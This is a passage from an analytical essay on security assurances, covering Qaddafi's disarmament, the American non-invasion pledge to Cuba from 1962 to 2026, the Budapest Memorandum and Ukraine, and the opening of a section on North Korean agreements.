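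For Qaddafi the answer made little practical difference, as the guarantor's condition shows. From 2003 to 2010 G was small, because he was cooperating against terrorism and Bush and Blair wanted to show other governments that disarmament paid off. The promise held, and keeping it required no sacrifice from anyone. In March 2011 G rose sharply, because Western leaders expected a massacre and the Arab League was asking for a no-fly zone. C was low, since the rebels would do the fighting on the ground and Libya had no weapon that could deter an air campaign. The outcome then depended on R, the penalty for breaking a promise, which was close to zero in the White House because hardly anyone there thought a promise was at stake. Officials who can honestly say that they never promised a ruler protection in such a case will not expect to be penalised for withholding it. During the bombing Qaddafi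 wrote to the US Congress and the European Parliament, among others, to remind them that he had cancelled his nuclear programme voluntarily, but the air strikes continued.

### Whether the programme could have saved him

According to Cigar, an unnamed member of Qaddafi's circle told a Russian reporter in 2011, "If there were an atom bomb, no one would be attacking us." He was probably right about a finished bomb. It would not have prevented the uprising, but it would have raised C enormously, and without foreign air strikes Qaddafi's army might well have retaken Benghazi.

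The nuclear programme that Qaddafi gave up had not yet produced a bomb. His son estimated that it would have done so by about the end of 2008, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks Libya would very likely still have had no bomb in 2011. By the autumn of 2003 the Americans had also seized his centrifuge parts and were closing in on his supplier. If he had refused the deal, he would have had a programme that his enemies knew about and that he could not easily complete, which could have provoked an attack without deterring one. If the chance of a working weapon by 2011 was, say, one in ten, the deal reduced his expected protection by a tenth of what a bomb would have provided. The mustard munitions he had hidden gave him no protection, because nobody abroad knew about them and so they could not deter an attack.

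Refusing would also have meant more years of American sanctions and threats. At the removal risks in the earlier example, 10 percent a year without a deal and 5 percent with one, Qaddafi's chance of still ruling eight years later was 43 percent if he refused and 66 percent if he signed. About a third of rulers who signed would still have fallen within those eight years, so his death is weak evidence that he chose badly. The calculation is different for a ruler whose weapons already work, which is one reason North Korean officials find the Libyan example so persuasive.

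## Cuba: the American pledge not to invade, 1962 to 2026

Qaddafi had no powerful ally who could punish Britain and the United States for attacking him, but Fidel Castro, who took power in Cuba in 1959, had the Soviet Union. In October 1962 the United States promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that it would not invade Cuba if he removed his missiles from the island. Neither side consulted Castro. The promise never became a treaty, but Cuba's Communist government is still in power 64 years later.

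### The exchange of October 1962

Khrushchev had good reason to think Castro needed protection. President John F. Kennedy's administration had sent an exile army to invade Cuba in 1961, then followed the invasion with a campaign of sabotage, paramilitary raids and attempts to assassinate Castro. According to *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), this campaign was the largest clandestine operation in the CIA's history. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to the island. Kennedy revealed the missiles on 22 October and ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

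Three days later Khrushchev told the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union might have to remove the missiles. In exchange he wanted "firm guarantees and pledges that the Americans will not attack Cuba", according to the notes in *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962). He thought this would save Cuba "for 2-3 more years", after which the Americans would find the island harder to deal with.

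Khrushchev made the offer to Kennedy in a private letter on 26 October. The United States would declare that it "will not invade Cuba with its forces" and would not support anyone else who planned to. The next day he broadcast a second message, which also asked the United States to withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, respect Cuba's sovereignty, stay out of its internal affairs and restrain others from attacking it.

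Kennedy answered Khrushchev's first letter. In the text the State Department later published, he offered to lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba", but only "upon the establishment of adequate arrangements through the United Nations" to confirm that the weapons had gone and would not return. He did not promise to stay out of Cuba's internal affairs or to refuse support for invasions by others. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, writing that the motives for arming Cuba had disappeared.

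The Jupiter missiles left Turkey under a separate, secret promise. On the evening of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles if Moscow kept the arrangement quiet. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* puts their number at 15. The Council on Foreign Relations' *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity* (2026) recounts that American officials had discussed removing them before the crisis because they were already obsolete. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. Kornbluh's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes Dobrynin's report that Kennedy feared such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career.

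The United States removed the Jupiters within six months. Although that promise was oral and deniable, Moscow could see when Washington had kept it. There is no date on which a promise not to invade has been fully kept. Khrushchev raised this problem in a letter of 11 December. He noted that he had already removed his weapons, while American compliance could not be "as clearly demonstrated" because it was "of a long-term nature". He hoped the pledge would outlast Kennedy's time in the White House.

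### Whether the pledge alone would have been enough

For decades most accounts attributed the outcome to Kennedy's threat to invade, and later accounts also credited the trade involving the Jupiter missiles. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book on coercion, Pauly argues that the pledge mattered more than the missile trade. He cites the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask the Presidium to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which did not mention the Jupiters. He also quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the Jupiter arrangement "was not needed". Pauly acknowledges that his is a minority view.

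The Soviet minutes mostly support it. In a second set of notes from 25 October, *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), Khrushchev offers to dismantle the missiles and admit UN inspectors in exchange for a commitment "not to touch Cuba". On 28 October, according to *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), he announced that the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle them and began dictating his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only later, when the session continues. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he discussed the secret offer with his colleagues.

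However, Khrushchev had increased his demands the day before. *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records his remark that if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". He also tried to get the promise about Turkey in writing, which suggests that he valued it. But he could have wanted the Jupiter missiles gone without needing their removal to settle.

It is harder to tell whether the pledge persuaded Khrushchev to retreat or gave him a respectable way to do it. On 25 October he warned his colleagues that if the Soviet side fired, the Americans would fire too, and he insisted that removing the missiles was "not capitulation". A leader looking for a way out of a war will accept a promise he can present as a success, even if he doesn't expect it to last, and Khrushchev's own forecast was only two or three years. The minutes support the claim that the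 pledge was enough once the threat was in place, but they can't show that he would have accepted it without the threat.

### A promise made to the patron

Most promises to rulers fail because a ruler whom the guarantor has overthrown cannot retaliate. A promise made to the ruler's patron can solve this problem, because the patron still can. In the guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, the patron raises R, which is what the guarantor loses by breaking its promise. Khrushchev told the Presidium that the missiles could appear in Cuba again if need be, and he warned Kennedy that Moscow would treat the pledge as a test of whether it could trust him in disputes elsewhere. Moscow also kept offensive weapons out of Cuba year after year and could stop doing so, whereas Libya surrendered its centrifuges once and had little left to withhold.

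The arrangement is less attractive to the client, because his patron decides how much his safety is worth. "The future depends not on Cuba but on our country," Khrushchev said on 25 October. The Soviet Union settled directly with Washington and even proposed inspections on Cuban soil without consulting the Cuban government, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a political analysis written in 1964. Khrushchev then assured Castro that Kennedy had provided "a guarantee" against invasion by the United States and its allies (Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*). Kennedy's assurance was conditional, and he had said only that he was confident other countries in the hemisphere would do likewise.

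Castro responded the same day with five demands: an end to the economic embargo, to subversion, to raids by exiles and to violations of Cuban airspace, and the return of the American naval base at Guantánamo. Kennedy's pledge covered none of these. Castro also refused to admit inspectors. The two superpowers had left him out of a settlement that depended on his consent, and his refusal gave Washington a reason never to complete the pledge.

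### A pledge "never formally buttoned down"

For some weeks the United States kept the option of invading. *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007) shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept preparing in case the settlement collapsed, and that readiness peaked on 15 November. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Moscow agreed to withdraw its bombers too. But thousands of Soviet troops stayed, along with short-range missiles, some of which could carry nuclear warheads.

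Khrushchev pressed for a formal declaration registered with the United Nations. In his reply of 14 December, Kennedy added the condition that Cuba commit no aggressive acts against any nation in the Western Hemisphere. The negotiators eventually gave up trying to agree on a text.

Eight years later President Richard Nixon asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for the exact wording of the American promise. Kissinger's staff drafted a reply, which the State Department published in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*. The reply described an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down". Castro's opposition had kept the Soviets from agreeing to acceptable verification, so the United States had "never made a formal non-invasion pledge", though each side had done what it said it would do.

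On 4 August 1970 the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuli Vorontsov, delivered a note complaining that Cuban exiles were resuming sabotage from American territory, and asked Washington to confirm the 1962 understanding. When Kissinger asked what he took the understanding to be, Vorontsov said that the United States would not invade Cuba, and that an oral statement would be enough. On 7 August Kissinger, on Nixon's authority, ruled out any American use of military force to change Cuba's "governmental structure".

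Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was a security assurance to a country. As Kissinger worded it, the pledge was a guarantee of the regime's survival, but only against military force. He did not mention inspections when he gave it.

Within weeks the Americans found what they took to be a Soviet submarine base under construction at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos. Kissinger told Dobrynin that if the ships left, Washington would treat the affair as a training exercise (Kissinger, *My Recent Conversations with Ambassador Dobrynin*). Moscow replied that it was not violating the 1962 understanding and would keep to it if the Americans did. On 9 October Kissinger handed over a note listing what Moscow must not build or service in Cuba, including nuclear weapons stores and repair yards for missile submarines.

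| Date | Who | What he asked or promised for Cuba | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1962 | Khrushchev, asking | No invasion, and no support for anyone planning one | Soviet ships bring no arms to Cuba |
| 27 October 1962 | Khrushchev, asking | Also no interference in internal affairs, and restraint of third parties | Missiles leave; Moscow makes a matching promise on Turkey |
| 27 October 1962 | Kennedy | Assurances against an invasion | UN arrangements to verify removal and prevent a return |
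| 14 December 1962 | Kennedy | The same | Also no aggression by Cuba in the hemisphere |
| 7 August 1970 | Kissinger, for Nixon | No military force to change the form of government | No offensive or nuclear weapons in Cuba |
| 9 October 1970 | Kissinger, for Nixon | Strict observance of the 1962 understanding | The Soviet Union does the same |

Neither Kennedy nor Nixon promised to refrain from covert action. On 22 November 1963, the day Kennedy was killed, a CIA officer in Paris offered a Cuban official a pen fitted with a needle for poisoning Castro. Killing Castro would not have broken the pledge, because it did not guarantee his personal safety.

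It was less clear whether the pledge covered exile raids, because Washington could stop some of them. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the FBI reported in August 1970 that exiles had hired two boats in Miami to sink a Soviet tanker, and the Coast Guard sent a cutter to escort the ship. Kissinger cited this to Vorontsov as evidence of good faith, although the escort protected a Soviet ship rather than Cuba.

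### Why the government lasted

Until 1991, the United States had several plausible reasons not to invade Cuba, and they all applied at once. The pledge seems to have had some influence in 1970, because Nixon's White House reaffirmed it within three days and used it to bargain over Cienfuegos. But the administration was not planning an invasion, so it gave up little by keeping the pledge. American officials who had taken part in the decisions of 1962 later wrote in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that keeping both promises had been "in our own clear interest".

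Soviet protection probably did more to keep Castro safe than the pledge did. An American landing in Cuba would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have met nuclear weapons on the beaches, which made C very high. One Soviet insider, whose recollections appear in *Mikoyan talks*, thought six regiments of Soviet troops could have defended the island without any missiles. If so, the troops who stayed behind protected Castro better than the pledge that replaced the missiles. The troops and the pledge also reinforced each other, since having soldiers on the island left Moscow well placed to respond if Washington broke its word.

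Lack of interest in changing Cuba's government is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not invade. Washington kept up its embargo in the hope of forcing Cuba's leaders to give in, so it still wanted a different government there, but it was unwilling to invade to get one.

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 removed two of these protections. Moscow cut off its subsidies and brought its remaining combat troops home, and the government that had received the American promise no longer existed. Russia inherited many Soviet treaties, but the pledge was not a treaty, and Nixon had tied American compliance to Soviet conduct. A defender of the pledge could reply that Moscow had done its part in full, that Nixon had reaffirmed the understanding without insisting on inspections, and that Cuba has kept its side by not hosting nuclear missiles since. This is a reasonable argument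 about good faith, but it gives Havana little to enforce, because R had depended mainly on what Moscow would do.

Cuba's government nevertheless outlived the Soviet Union by more than three decades, which neither Soviet troops nor a Soviet threat can explain. They may still have been necessary before 1991, because the Soviet collapse also lowered G. Without a rival superpower behind it, Cuba was a much smaller danger to the United States, which therefore had less to gain from invading.

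### The pressure campaign of 2026

G rose again in 2026. In January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and within days President Donald Trump announced that Cuba would be next. The United States cut off Cuba's supply of Venezuelan oil and threatened tariffs on other countries that sent it fuel. After the Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the tariffs, the administration imposed sanctions in May and November on foreigners who did business with Cuba (Bickerton 2026, *Trump Says Cuba Will 'Soon' Be Free*). Between January and September the national electricity grid partly or completely collapsed at least six times, and some blackouts lasted more than a day.

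None of this breaks the wording of 1962 or 1970, which concerned only military force, but it does directly attack the government's hold on power. Sebastián Arcos, a Cuba specialist at Florida International University, told Newsweek that part of the plan was to open cracks within the regime and "erode confidence in its survivability". The sanctions raise the removal risk in the ruler's calculation by persuading officials that the government may not last. An invasion would contradict what Kissinger told Vorontsov, but there is no longer a Soviet government to object.

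The survival of Cuba's leaders now depends mostly on C, the cost of removing them. Averre (2026), in *Trump's Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo*, found the government still firmly in power in early November. Christopher Hernandez-Roy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told him that the war with Iran, which began in February, had drawn military forces away from the Caribbean. The war's unpopularity also made an attack on Cuba riskier for Trump unless it succeeded at once.

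Cuba is also a harder target than Venezuela was. A network of party officials, generals and intelligence chiefs holds power, so removing President Miguel Díaz-Canel, or the 95-year-old Raúl Castro, might bring in someone less willing to cooperate. The shortage of forces is the obstacle most likely to disappear soon. At a rally on 23 October Trump suggested that warships returning from Iran would stop off the Cuban coast and force the leaders to surrender. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said in August that there was no hurry and that he wanted Cuba on an irreversible path to change by 2028.

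Trump's party then lost control of both houses of Congress in the November elections, partly because of the Iran war. *Can Cuba Survive Two More Years of Trump?* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that he still said afterwards he would "certainly consider" using force in Cuba before his term ends in January 2029. Cuba's ambassador to the United Nations, Ernesto Soberón Guzmán, told Newsweek that any military action would be an international crime and that most Americans would support a respectful relationship. On 4 December, with Díaz-Canel still president, Trump said that Cuba would soon be free and that its leaders wanted to make a deal.

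## Ukraine: the Budapest Memorandum and its breach

Unlike Washington's pledge to Cuba, the commitments to Ukraine were in a text that both sides signed. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and John Major signed six commitments to Ukraine on behalf of the United States, Russia and Britain. In return, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its soil and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce such weapons. Russia broke the commitments in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and again in 2022, when it invaded on a much larger scale.

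The promises to Qaddafi and Castro mattered to them because both meant to rule for life. The Budapest commitments covered Ukraine's borders, whoever governed the country. The president who had negotiated most of the bargain lost an election five months before the signing.

### What Ukraine held

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. The arsenal included 176 intercontinental missiles that could carry 1,240 warheads, 44 heavy bombers with cruise missiles, and about 2,500 smaller tactical weapons, according to Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations and later became ambassador in Kyiv (*The Trilateral Process*, 2016). The roughly 1,900 long-range warheads alone outnumbered the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined.

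Ukraine could not readily fire these weapons. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave the launch codes to Yeltsin on 25 December 1991. Officials in Moscow and Kyiv later said that launching a missile based in Ukraine had required orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. If they were right, President Leonid Kravchuk could block a launch but not order one. The Russians suspected the Ukrainians of trying to gain the ability to launch alone. American officials thought Ukraine might have the skill to do so but considered the Russian fears exaggerated.

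Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, which the Americans learned almost by accident. In the autumn of 1993, an American official mentioned in passing that Russian troops guarded the warhead bunkers. The Ukrainians asked why anyone would think so, since the only Russian servicemen left in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Moscow already knew that Ukraine had custody and was not very worried, though it had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

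### Warheads for reactor fuel

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had renounced nuclear weapons in 1990, four years after the Chornobyl disaster, and by May 1992 the tactical weapons had gone to Russia. The dispute was over the terms for giving up the rest, including what would protect Ukraine afterwards and who would pay for the uranium in the warheads and for dismantling the missiles. In September 1993 Presidents Kravchuk and Yeltsin announced a deal, which collapsed amid accusations that a Ukrainian adviser had deleted the word "all" from a promise to transfer all nuclear weapons. The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed a Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. According to the American record held by the Clinton Library (1994), Yeltsin told the others that their signatures had "legal, political and moral power".

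The annex, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Trilateral Statement* (1994), set out the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million so that fuel deliveries could begin and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. The presidents put two sensitive terms in private letters. Ukraine would finish transferring its warheads by 1 June 1996, a date Kravchuk did not want his parliament to see, and Russia would pay for the tactical weapons it had already received. The two governments later agreed that Russia would pay by writing off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt.

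The exchange of warheads for fuel worked very well. Trains carried warheads to Russia and fuel to Ukraine, and each side could stop if the other did. The last warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day early. But security could not be delivered in stages, so the assurances still faced the usual commitment problem.

### The six commitments

In July 1993 Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed a treaty on security guarantees, and the Americans pushed back hard. According to Pifer, neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, also feared that other former Soviet states would ask for the same. His officials avoided both problems by restating to Ukraine promises that the United States had already made, mainly in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

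The full text appears in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994).

| | What the three powers undertook | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | No duty to act if another signatory fails to |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against its territorial integrity or political independence | Exceptions for self-defence and for force that the UN Charter allows |
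| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to bend Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interest and so gain advantages | Depends on the purpose of the pressure |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Nothing about conventional attack; all three powers hold a veto |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine | Exception if Ukraine attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear power |
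| 6 | To consult if a question arises about these commitments | No deadline, and no penalty for staying away |

The fifth commitment is what Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, calls a negative assurance, a promise by nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. A positive assurance is a promise to help such a state if it is threatened or attacked with nuclear weapons. The fourth commitment is a weak positive assurance, since it promises only a request to the Security Council. The sixth was the only real addition in 1994, and Kyiv valued it highly because it offered at least a procedure for disputes.

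The American drafters used "assurances" because "guarantees" implied the kind of commitment the United States had given its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so before the Moscow summit American officials stated for the negotiating record that "guarantee" in those languages meant "assurance" in English. The Russian and Ukrainian delegations agreed. But the Ukrainian and Russian versions of the Budapest text are still titled as memoranda on security "guarantees", and Ukraine published the document in its collection of international treaties. Kyiv's diplomats understood what they had signed, but a Ukrainian citizen reading it in Ukrainian would have had good reason to think that three great powers had guaranteed her country's security.

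In practice, a guarantee and an assurance differ in how they affect the guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, when Russia is the party that might break its word. A guarantee from the United States would have raised C, because an invader would have had to expect American forces. An assurance left C dependent on the Ukrainian army and could raise only R, the penalty for breaking a promise. Each signatory also answered only for itself. If Russia attacked with conventional weapons, the memorandum required the other two to consult.

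### What Kravchuk stood to gain

The dangers Kravchuk faced were a hostile parliament, a collapsing economy and an election. No foreign power was threatening to remove him from office or offering to keep him there. In January 1994, with the press already reporting a deal, Clinton stopped in Kyiv on his way to Moscow and found Kravchuk having second thoughts. Clinton warned him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States, and Kravchuk gave way.

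American officials offered Kravchuk the stopover as a small personal reward in recognition of his role. In March he visited Washington, where the main announcement was $700 million in planned American aid. The secrecy about the 1996 deadline also spared him a fight at home. These modest private benefits helped him look successful, but they weren't enough to keep him in office. He came first in the opening round on 26 June, short of a majority, and lost the run-off on 10 July to Leonid Kuchma, his former prime minister.

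Ukraine kept to the bargain when Kuchma replaced Kravchuk as president. As prime minister, Kuchma had said that Ukraine should confirm itself as a nuclear state for the time being, but as president he pressed the Rada to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the memorandum in Budapest. Most of what Ukraine received, such as fuel, debt relief and better relations with the West, went to the country, so a new president had the same reasons to want it. Kravchuk returned to parliament after losing office and died in 2022 at the age of 88. A ruler like Qaddafi could be killed if he lost office, so he would need more than benefits to his country.

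An elected leader's private stake can still distort the choice, though in the opposite direction from a dictator's. Suppose a president has an 80 percent chance each year of remaining in office for another year, and discounts the future at 5 percent a year. If he cares only about what happens while he holds office, he gives an invasion twenty years away 0.4 percent of the weight of one today. A citizen who discounts the future at the same rate and expects to be alive gives it 36 percent. Nothing suggests that Kravchuk reasoned this way, and his hesitation in January suggests he did not. But this difference in incentives is why a democracy may accept a weak promise about the distant future more readily than its people should want.

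### Belarus and the clause on economic coercion

Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had also inherited Soviet missiles, received memoranda with the same commitments that day. Alexander Lukashenko, who signed for Belarus, had become president in the same month as Kuchma but has never given up the office. International observers have judged none of the presidential elections since then to be fair. A survival guarantee would be worth a great deal to a ruler like him, but the memorandum did not include one.

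In 2013 Belarus invoked the Budapest Memorandum's third commitment, against economic coercion, which was the closest the document came to protecting a ruler. The United States had imposed sanctions on Lukashenko, other officials and state companies over rigged elections and the jailing of opponents, and Belarus complained that these broke the commitment. The American embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding, but that Washington took its political commitments seriously and did not think it had broken them. It argued that the sanctions aimed to protect Belarusians' human rights and stop the spread of weapons, and sought no advantage for the United States.

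The American reply fits the wording, which forbids coercion meant to serve the coercer's own interest. But the Belarusian complaint had some basis, since the sanctions did aim to change how a sovereign government ran its elections and courts, and few governments will admit to imposing sanctions for selfish reasons. On the American reading, the clause leaves a repressive ruler open to almost any economic pressure that a democracy is likely to apply. An autocrat who wants protection from sanctions over his conduct at home would need an explicit promise, and it is hard to imagine a US president signing one.

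Lukashenko found more useful protection in Russia. During the mass protests of 2020, Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a reserve of Russian police to send to Belarus if the situation got out of control. Putin was promising to protect the regime itself, and he had troops close by. In 2022, Belarus dropped its constitutional commitment to be free of nuclear weapons, and it has since accepted Russian ones.

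### The breaches of 2014 and 2022

In February 2014, after months of protest, President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv. Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea, Russia annexed it in March, and a Moscow-backed war began in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine requested consultations under the sixth commitment. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was also in Paris but did not attend. Russia later vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have declared the Crimean referendum invalid. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, almost twenty years after signing it.

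Russia offered several legal defences. Putin said that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was now a new state, and Russia had signed nothing with that state. The Foreign Ministry argued that Russia had never promised to force part of Ukraine's population to stay in Ukraine against its will. It also accused the West of breaking the memorandum first by threatening Ukraine's leaders with sanctions during the protests. Lavrov later maintained that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons.

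Lavrov's argument contradicts the text, whose first two commitments are to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force of any kind. The argument about Crimea's population leaves out the Russian troops who were there before the vote. Putin's argument is the most interesting here because it turns a promise to a country into a promise to its ruler, which lapses when he loses power. Under international law, a state's obligations survive a change of government, and Moscow itself had relied on that rule when it held Kuchma to what Kravchuk had agreed. Even if all these arguments were right about the memorandum, the UN Charter would still have forbidden the annexation.

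The United States and Britain responded in 2014 with sanctions, training and aid, but President Obama declined to send lethal weapons. Five days before the invasion of February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times since 2014 without result. He added that if a fourth attempt failed, Ukraine would have the right to doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994. Putin then invoked self-defence under the UN Charter, which the memorandum's second commitment allows as an exception, and Russia vetoed another resolution. This time the United States and Britain sent very large quantities of weapons, but still no troops to fight.

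Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) makes the common complaint that the other signatories did too little to stop Russia. That may be a fair political judgement, particularly for 2014, but only Russia breached the memorandum. Washington and London attended the one set of consultations that took place and sent Ukraine far more help than the text required. They kept their promises, but they had promised too little for the situation. Within a year of Russia's 2014 breach, the former State Department official Robert Einhorn expected states to be less willing to accept "weak" assurances in place of nuclear weapons, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 47*.

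### Whether Ukraine could have kept a deterrent

Before the memorandum existed, John Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that only nuclear weapons would reliably deter Moscow, because Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces and no outside power, including the United States, would give it a meaningful guarantee. He was right about the guarantee but wrong to doubt that Ukraine would hand its arsenal to Russia, the state it feared most.

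Pifer, in an account first published in 2011, thought the weapons would have given Ukraine little or no benefit. Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day explaining to diplomats and defence officials what keeping them would involve. Ukraine would have had to build its own launch control system, make tritium to replace what decays inside warheads, and rely on designs it could not test. This would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. Keeping the weapons would also have cut Ukraine off from the West. The National Security Archive likewise concludes from the diplomatic record that keeping them "wasn't really an option" in 1994.

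Pifer wrote that few people in the 1990s saw a risk of a major military clash with Russia. That part of his case has aged badly, because a deterrent would have been meant for that risk. His technical argument has held up better. In *Inheriting the Bomb*, Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the Soviet nuclear break-up, takes a middle position. Ukraine could not control launches or make new warheads, but its missile factories, scientists and custody of the weapons gave it a head start. It could probably have built a deterrent eventually if it had accepted the cost and isolation.

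The dates support her. The Ukrainian officers estimated that a warhead would last 10 to 15 years at most, and many were due to expire by the end of the 1990s. By 2014 nearly everything Ukraine had inherited would have been useless. To deter Russia then, Ukraine would have needed a working warhead industry, which it would have had to build under sanctions while Moscow watched and perhaps prepared to attack. Mearsheimer may be right that Ukraine would have been safe if it had come through all this, but the dispute depends on whether it could have, which is much less certain.

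Ukraine also had some leverage to seek a better bargain. The Clinton administration was eager enough to remove the weapons that it found money at short notice. But it had refused a treaty outright, and in 1994 it was hard to imagine the Senate agreeing to fight Russia for a country three years old. Ukraine could probably have got more money, but probably not a security guarantee.

### The guarantee talks of 2025 and 2026

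Ukrainian officials now treat Budapest as a list of mistakes to avoid. In December 2024 the foreign ministry called the memorandum a monument to short-sightedness and said Ukraine would accept no substitute for NATO membership. A year later Zelensky offered to drop the bid, but only in exchange for binding guarantees from the United States and European countries. He wanted Congress to vote on the American guarantee, a step the drafters of 1994 had carefully avoided. When Washington offered a 15-year term, he asked for up to 50 years. In January 2026 Britain and France declared that they intended to station troops in Ukraine after a ceasefire.

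The American offer is modelled on Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. At a meeting in Berlin on 19 November 2026, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said the president was ready to consider such an arrangement. But American negotiators have privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, according to *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026). The "Article 5-like" formula does not settle who would respond to an attack or whether they would have to use force. "This has to be on paper," Zelensky told the newspaper. He wanted guarantees that would last for decades, not only the two years Trump has left.

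Ratifying a security guarantee for Ukraine would not be enough to make it reliable either. NATO's Article 5 lets each ally decide what action to take, including whether to fight. Members find it credible largely because of NATO's joint command and the American soldiers stationed in Europe, who would probably be among the first casualties of an attack. Without troops in Ukraine, a president in 2040 could interpret the guarantee however he liked. This is presumably why Zelensky has told allies that he does not understand what American commitments would mean without soldiers or bases.

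Russia is the other obstacle. Zadorozhnyy points out that guarantees strong enough to persuade Kyiv may be the ones Moscow refuses to accept. Ukraine is ready to stop fighting along the present front line without recognising Russia's annexations, but Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026) lists Moscow's territorial demands and its opposition to European forces as major barriers. Russia could sign in 1994 because the assurances took nothing away from it at the time, whereas an effective guarantee would have to take away its chance to attack again.

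On 30 November Zelensky met General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, and European Union officials in Kyiv. He said afterwards that the guarantees were "taking on a much more concrete form" and that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed specific options. Basmat (2026), in *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*, adds that Zelensky had still seen no written commitment to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, though the 1994 memorandum contained commitments to both. His government is preparing the "Ukraine Prosperity Plan", a document on guarantees and reconstruction, to present to Trump and members of Congress.

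## North Korea: three decades of offered assurances

The Budapest commitments applied to Ukraine regardless of who governed it. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so a promise to the country is hard to separate from a promise to its ruler. Between 1994 and 2018, the United States offered North Korea some form of security assurance in four agreed texts. The United States has not attacked North Korea since the Korean War ended in 1953, so it has kept the central promise. In the three decades after 1994, North Korea went from one small working reactor to an arsenal of dozens of nuclear weapons.

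| Text | American pledge on safety | What North Korea undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, October 1994 | To "provide formal assurances" against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | To freeze its plutonium reactors and later dismantle them |
| Joint communique, October 2000 | No "hostile intent", respect for sovereignty, no interference in internal affairs | To launch no long-range missiles while missile talks continued |
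| Six-party Joint Statement, September 2005 | "No intention to attack or invade", with nuclear or conventional weapons | To abandon all nuclear weapons and programmes and return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Singapore statement, June 2018 | "Security guarantees", undefined | To work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula |

None of these was a treaty, and none obliged the United States to defend anyone. In the field's usual terminology, they were all security assurances, including the one that used the word "guarantees".

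### The agreements of 1994, 2000 and 2005

The Agreed Framework mostly traded energy for a nuclear freeze. North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that separated plutonium from the spent fuel, and it stopped work on two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in the meantime. The clause on North Korea's safety, which the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* quotes, committed the United States only to providing assurances later.

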